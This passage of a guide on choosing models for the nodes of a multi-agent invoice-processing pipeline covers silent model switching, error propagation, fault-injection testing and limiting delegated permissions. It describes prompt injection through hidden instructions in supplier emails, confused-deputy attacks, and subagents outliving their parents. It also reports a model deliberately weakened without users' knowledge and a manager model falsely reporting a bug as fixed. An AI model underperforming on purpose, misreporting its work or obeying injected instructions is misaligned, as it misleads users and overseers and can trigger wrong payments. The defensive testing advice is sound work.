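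The arrangement had changed by October, when OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. OpenAI had meanwhile trained ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies, again by the company's own measure. The change suggests that OpenAI valued a quick reply, and that training for a particular situation can replace some of the benefit of a stronger model.

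Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that, to save money, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to reasoning models in December 2025 for users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan.

### Switches that nobody notices

A user can read every reply and still miss a change of model, because few people would think to ask which model is answering. When OpenAI tested its safety routing, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the system switched models one message at a time and would name the active model "when asked" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

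When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately made the model's answers to requests about building advanced AI less effective, without telling users. After researchers protested, it changed the rule so that Fable either refuses the request or hands it over, and notifies the user.

When Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model, they label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, but the label doesn't help if no one is reading. The apps also stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation, so an unattended job could finish on a model that nobody chose. Most pipelines use the API, where switching is off unless the customer sets it up. With switching off, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. A pipeline that checks only the status code could treat a missing or half-finished answer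 as complete.

This could happen to the invoice company even if it never asks about biology, because the classifiers also examine the files a model reads. If the company bought laboratory toxins, for example, a supplier's contract might trigger a switch at the investigating node. A dishonest supplier might add such text on purpose, hoping to reach an older model that is easier to fool. The company should record which model handled each invoice and why that model stopped, and send any invoice with an unexpected switch to a clerk before payment.

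## Testing the whole pipeline and revising the choice

A pipeline can fail too often even when every node has a suitable model. If each of five nodes handles 98% of its cases correctly, and their failures are independent, all five will handle a case correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If all 800 monthly invoices went through every node, about 77 would have at least one mistake. Most invoices match and skip two of the nodes, so their chance of being handled correctly is 94%. Each node would have to be right 99.6% of the time for the full chain to reach 98%.

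Real failures aren't fully independent. A confusing invoice may cause errors at several nodes at once, so fewer invoices go wrong overall, but later nodes are less likely to catch the ones that do. Using different models only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

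The 98% can also be misleading. Companies usually test a node on correct inputs, but in the pipeline it has to work with whatever the previous node produced.

### How a misread amount becomes a fact

Suppose the company orders $8,400 of consulting. The consultant works fewer days than planned and emails an invoice for $4,800, with the original quote further down the same email. The reading node takes the total from the quote and records $8,400. The matching node finds that amount on the order and marks the invoice as matched. Because the order was for consulting, there is no warehouse receipt to check it against. The paying node receives a matched invoice for less than $10,000 from a supplier on the manager's list, and pays $3,600 too much.

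The matching and paying nodes did what their own tests require. The email contained two amounts, and a careful reader could have seen that one was only a quote. The invoice record contains only one amount and nothing to show that it might be wrong.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the effect of plausible wrong values like this one. Agents did the same task twice, once normally and once with a wrong but valid value in their first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool returned a normal weather report for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where no call produced an error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. The agents were mostly older models, and their instructions left out details of how to call the tools, which helps explain why they failed so often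 even without the planted error.

Agents handle visible faults much better than hidden ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent setups passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of tests in which the tool returned bad data.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which nodes pass each other fixed fields instead of free text. This would catch a missing amount but not the $8,400, which is a valid entry. *AgentAsk* (2025) suggests checking the source of a value when one agent passes it to the next. The reading node could attach the line of text each figure came from, so a separate check could confirm the line belongs to the invoice and not a quote.

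Such checks are most useful early in the pipeline. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three models in which a planner answered first and the other two could correct its answer. The vast majority of the mistakes left in the final answers began with the planner.

The company can also measure which node most needs help. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked how errors passed between agents and looked for the agent whose work had deteriorated most, after accounting for errors it inherited from earlier agents. Giving that agent retrieved evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval.

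### Where to put the stronger model

Agent pipelines commonly have cheap models do the work and a strong model check it at the end. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, March 2026) compared this with having the strong model direct the work from the start. The comparison used 200 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the weak one.

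| What Sonnet did | What GPT-5-mini did | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 51% |
| Reviewed the finished work and sent back corrections | Everything else | 53% |
| Chose what to look for, wrote the plan and reviewed the result | Searched the files and wrote the code | 62% |
| Everything | Nothing | 60% |

Review alone added 2 points to the weak model's score, while active direction added 11. With 200 tasks, a 2-point gain could easily be chance. Liu also adjusted the review-only version during the test, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. But the directed version matched Sonnet working alone and, by Liu's estimate, used about a fifth as much of Sonnet's processing.

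Direction helped only when the manager was stronger than the worker. When GPT-5-mini directed another copy of itself, the pair solved 21 of 50 tasks, while one copy alone solved 22.

Sonnet did all this without access to the files. In early trials where the manager could open them, it tended to report that the problem was already fixed, and it solved at most one of five tasks. Five tasks are very few, but the result fits the split suggested earlier for the investigating node, in which a weak model searches and a strong model with no tools writes the finding. Liu's study suggests that the strong model should also decide what to search for and request more searches when the first reports aren't enough, though it can still miss information that it had no reason to request.

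Other experiments also favour giving the stronger model to the node that decides what the others do. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. The success rate fell from about 79% to 10% when the central agent used a small model, but didn't change significantly when all the other agents used small models instead.

The most capable model isn't always the best planner. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested 81 combinations of a planner and a solver on questions that required search. Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst planner because it often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. Accuracy was 31.71% with Opus in both roles and 74.27% with the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver.

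A weak model at the end of the pipeline can also spoil good work. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) ran a planner, a coder and a reviewer on 135 programming tasks. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 as planner and reviewer lowered the success rate by 6.7 points. The reviewer produced the final code, so Haiku could change anything Opus wrote, but the drop may also have come from poor plans. A single call to Opus solved about as many tasks as three Opus nodes at less than a third of the cost, so removing a node may be better than upgrading it.

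These studies counted completed tasks, not harm. A check just before payment is worthwhile even if it rarely improves the result, because it is the last chance to stop a mistake that nobody can undo.

### How authority spreads

An orchestrator that delegates work may also pass on its own permissions. Suppose the investigating node starts a subagent on a cheaper, weaker model to search old emails. If the subagent inherits all its parent's permissions, it can also write in the case file. Instructions that a supplier hid in an email could then make the subagent record a false finding there, even if they would not fool the stronger model.

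Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each handoff, so that the search subagent could read one supplier's emails and do nothing else. They also warn that subagents can keep running after their parent has stopped, so stopping the parent should stop them too, and a time limit should end them if that fails.

Authority can also spread without anyone granting it, as when a false record from the reading node makes the paying node send money. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent that has it to act on its behalf. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to this because they tend to trust the requests they receive.

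They propose checking authority again at every sensitive action. The program that holds the company's bank login could look up the order and the warehouse receipt itself, instead of relying on the word "matched". Until it does, the company should choose the reading node's model as if that node could make payments.

### A test of the whole pipeline

Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system in a safe environment and planting faults where one agent hands work to another. The invoice company could run the test as follows.

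1. **Build a copy of the pipeline.** It should have the same models, tools and permissions, but invented suppliers and a dummy bank account. Run 100 invoices with known correct outcomes through it several times, because the same setup can give different results.
2. **Plant faults at each node.** Examples are a wrong amount in an invoice record, a false match, and a finding that leaves out a document. Add harmless instructions to the material each node reads, such as a request to enter TEST-0000 as the order number. If the node obeys, the entry shows it.
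3. **Count the failures that reach an irreversible action.** Here, that means a wrong payment from the dummy account. Run each invoice with and without the fault to see what the fault changed.
4. **Change the model at one node.** Keep everything else the same and repeat the test, then do this for each of the other nodes.
5. **Repeat the test without human review.** In the runs with review, the company's own clerks should do the checking at their normal pace.

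The company should check the account itself instead of relying on a model's judgment of whether the run went well. When Gurram had a panel of language models judge the paired runs, their judgments showed a 2.5-point increase in errors, while checking the actual values and records showed a 22-point increase.

The company should also look at what each node saw before it failed. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent saw evidence against the fault in time. If the matching node read a warehouse record and ignored it, a stronger model may help. If it never opened the record, the company can require that step.

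Removing the reviewers shows how much the result depends on them. For example, with a clerk reviewing the matches, 6 of 100 planted faults might end in a wrong payment whether the model at the matching node is weak or strong. Without the clerk, the figure might be 30 for the weak model and 10 for the strong one, a difference that the clerk's review had hidden.

With three candidate models and five nodes, changing one node at a time takes 11 setups, while trying every combination takes 243. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) notes that changes tested separately may alter how agents behave together, so the shorter test can miss interactions. The company should run the full test again on the combination it plans to use. To search more widely, it could use the best method in Hua and colleagues' tests, which found near-optimal combinations with 62% to 76% less testing than trying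 them all.

### Signs of a wrong assignment

The test covers only faults that the company thought to plant. Its everyday records can reveal others.

| Sign | What it may mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Later nodes or clerks often correct the node's work** | The model is too weak, or its input is unclear | Try a stronger model on the same cases. If the errors continue, fix the input |
| **Retries are rising** | The node is getting cases its model can't handle | Send those cases straight to a stronger model or a clerk |
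| **A clerk approves nearly everything unchanged** | The node is reliable, or the clerk has stopped reading | Plant faulty drafts. If the clerk misses them, lighten the clerk's workload and choose the model as if nobody reviewed the node |
| **The node acts outside its task** | Its permissions are too wide, or the model looks for ways around obstacles | Remove the permission and test again. If the model finds another route, replace it |

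In the three-model chains, Barrak also recorded how often each model repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. As the final critic, Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 3.0% and a harm rate of 1.9%. These were older models answering multiple-choice questions, but the two rates are useful for any node that can change another's work, because a node that spoils nearly as much as it repairs probably isn't worth keeping.

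In *OptAgent* (2026), which tested agents that help run buildings, the orchestrator often produced a correct plan, but mid-tier models further down the pipeline tried to work it out again and got it wrong. Telling those models to follow the plan, or giving them a narrower task, may fix the problem without paying for a better model.

A low number of retries is weak evidence that a node is working well. In Zettl and Gosmar's experiment, 28.8% of the runs that a router sent to Haiku failed, and the researchers knew this because they could test the code. The matching node has no such test, so it could make as many mistakes without causing any retries.

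### When to test again

**A new model version** calls for a new test, even if the model is better overall. Haiku 5.5 resisted hidden instructions far better than Haiku 4.5, so an upgrade might make a small model acceptable where it wasn't before. But the old model's settings may not suit the new one. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) describes a system that used its models' confidence to decide which agents to consult. When the researchers swapped in a new model without adjusting for how it expressed confidence, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.1%. Zettl and Gosmar also warn that the default amount of reasoning differs between versions, so the company should set it explicitly.

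**A new tool or permission** also affects nodes other than the one that receives it. If the company lets the investigating node email suppliers, it should repeat the planted-instruction test at every node whose work that node reads.

**Changing who reviews the work** can alter the catch rate as much as changing the model. A new clerk may know less about accounts, and an experienced one may have twice as many drafts to read after a colleague leaves. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when a reviewer exceeds it.

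**The provider may silently substitute another model**, and this is the hardest change to notice because the model's name may stay the same. The company can run the same 50 test invoices through each node every week and compare the results. If a node that normally gets 48 right drops to 40, something has almost certainly changed. A drop to 46 could be chance, so the company should run more invoices before changing anything.
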